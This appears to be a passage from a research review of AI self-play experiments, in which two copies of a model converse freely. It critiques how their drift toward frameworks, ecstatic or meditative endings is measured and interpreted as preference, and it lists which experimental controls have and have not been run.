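A small informal survey in February 2026 extended open self-play to a wide range of models. The experimenter ran each model for 30 turns from five opening prompts that invited it to discuss whatever it liked. Most of the leading commercial models ended in a recognisable way. Two copies of GPT-5.2 designed frameworks and kept refining them, while two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast produced increasingly fragmented, ecstatic prose. The agreement across prompts shows that the exact wording matters little, but the prompts were almost paraphrases of each other, so they didn't test whether a different situation would change the ending.

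The experimenter also told two copies of GPT-5.2 not to produce frameworks or structured artefacts. This delayed them, but by turn 22 the copies had built a branching decision procedure. When the experimenter combined the ban with a request to discuss climbing, three runs stayed on climbing to the end, although the discussion became extremely technical. The opening prompt changed the topic but not the analytical manner, which looks more like a stable habit than a preference for any subject.

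Checkpoints of the open OLMo models provide some evidence that drift in long conversations isn't simply the assistant's training wearing away, which should have left the models writing like base models. Checkpoints from the first stage of fine-tuning did get stuck repeating themselves, but they often repeated stock assistant phrases, such as offers of help. Checkpoints from after reinforcement learning more often ended in a calm, meditative style, which the additional training seems to have created or at least made more common. There were about five runs per checkpoint, so this is a hint at most.

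One reader noticed that in some of the runs, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to know immediately that two AI instances were talking, although the stated system prompt said only that the model was a helpful assistant. The code also contained an unused system prompt, and the reader suspected that the experimenter had used it for these runs by mistake. The experimenter's reply did not address this. If the reader was right, a difference between Claude and the other models could come from a difference in their instructions.

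In another run, Claude Opus 4.5 appeared to reveal that it had been a human all along. A reader pointed out that the message began with the label that marks the user's turn in Claude's chat format, followed by a note that the conversation had finished. The word "complete" in the preceding text may have led the model to continue the transcript as a document, including the next speaker's turn. The experimenter had seen this only once, and the run reached its 30-turn limit soon afterwards. It illustrates how the format of a loop can produce what looks like a dramatic statement by the model.

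### When the question creates the clusters

Transcripts are long and hard to compare, so experimenters sometimes add a probe prompt, a fixed question asked at the same point in every conversation. They then group the answers and treat each group as a state the conversation had reached. But the question itself may have produced the groups. Suppose a researcher ends every run by asking for a single symbol that captures the moment. After spiritual conversations, 45% of answers are a star, 35% a wave and 20% a circle. After conversations about meal planning, the figures are 44%, 36% and 20%. Since the answers are nearly the same for both topics, the three clusters show how the model answers that question rather than where the conversations went.

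Ko and Geiping's measurements of opinion have a version of this problem. After each turn, the model rated its agreement with six fixed statements about the topic. In neutral self-play, Grok 4.1's ratings settled on the supportive side and Claude Haiku's settled below the midpoint. The researchers call this a "model-intrinsic baseline", but the models might give the same ratings to the same statements without any conversation. Asking for the ratings on fresh prompts would show whether they do. This objection applies less to the embeddings, because they come from the debates themselves.

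Anthropic's open conversations have no closing probe, but the opening prompt can have a similar effect. It tells an AI that it is connected to another AI and can act freely, which makes the models' own nature an obvious subject. Strangers at a conference often start by asking about each other's work, but that doesn't show it is what they most like to discuss. To test whether the prompt explains the models' choice of subject, an evaluator could connect two copies in an equally free situation with a different obvious subject, such as a shared blank page for a story.

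### From endpoint to preference

The ending of a self-play conversation might reflect the model's preferences, because the model makes every choice, including the subject, which a user would normally choose. But the model chooses only one reply at a time, not the ending. A model that always replies a little more warmly than its partner will reach effusive gratitude without ever having compared it with another ending.

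In Anthropic's comparison, more than half of Mythos Preview's conversations end in circular talk about being unable to finish. This is a counterexample to the idea that endpoints reveal preferences, because the model writes attempts to stop in those turns. That the software requires another reply is a much simpler explanation than that the model prefers being unable to finish.

Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 transcripts of its self-conversations and asked it to interpret them. The model said they showed positive, joyous states, if it has experiences at all, and concluded that such conversations should continue. This is weak evidence that it had been steering toward those states, because a model that tends to describe texts generously might describe many other conversations the same way. Anthropic reports no comparison with transcripts that ended differently.

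Conversations that the two copies could leave are more relevant. The copies typically stopped after about seven turns, but if the spiritual ending were a goal, they should often have continued until they reached it. This is evidence against a strong preference for that ending, though a model that can't anticipate where a conversation will go might leave before reaching something it would have liked.

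The most direct evidence comes from a separate experiment in the Opus 4 card. Anthropic offered the model pairs of tasks, told it to complete the one it preferred, and used 75 rounds of comparisons to rate the tasks. Claude Opus 4 chose free-choice tasks over prescribed ones and avoided harmful tasks, but showed no consistent preference for any topic. The topics were broad categories such as science and humanities, so a narrower interest in consciousness could have gone unnoticed. One of the highest-rated tasks was to write a short poem about a complex philosophical concept. A better test of that interest would offer consciousness as one of the options and require the model to give up something small to choose it.

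### Which controls have been run

Anthropic has the largest samples, and only Ko and Geiping systematically pair different models. None of the work described here holds the conversation history fixed and changes who wrote it. However, a model's predictions have lower entropy on its own text, which suggests that authorship could matter in self-play.

| Control | Who ran it, and on what | What is still missing |
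|---|---|---|
| Many repeated runs | Anthropic: 200 conversations per model | The stochastic floor for each prompt |
| Different opening prompts | Anthropic: phrasings of one invitation; Ko and Geiping: 20 debate topics | Open conversations that start from concrete or gloomy subjects |
| Option to leave | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 | Turn-by-turn comparison with conversations that can't end |
| Task or assigned role | Anthropic: audits of Claude Opus 4; Ko and Geiping: opposing and neutral roles | A neutral task matched in length, with the same kind of partner |
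| Mixed pairs | Ko and Geiping: Claude Haiku 4.5 in debates | Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 in open conversation with other models |
| Partner that adds nothing | Anthropic: repeated "hi" to Mythos Preview | The same test at scale on Claude Opus 4 |
| Choice between alternatives | Anthropic: pairs of tasks | A choice that includes the themes of the conversations |
| Fresh prompts with equal freedom | Nobody in these studies | Many single answers, scored with the same categories as the conversations |
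| Swapped history | Nobody in these studies | Another model's text on the same theme, and reciprocal swaps |
| Temperature | Nobody in these studies | A sweep with a fresh-prompt baseline at each setting |
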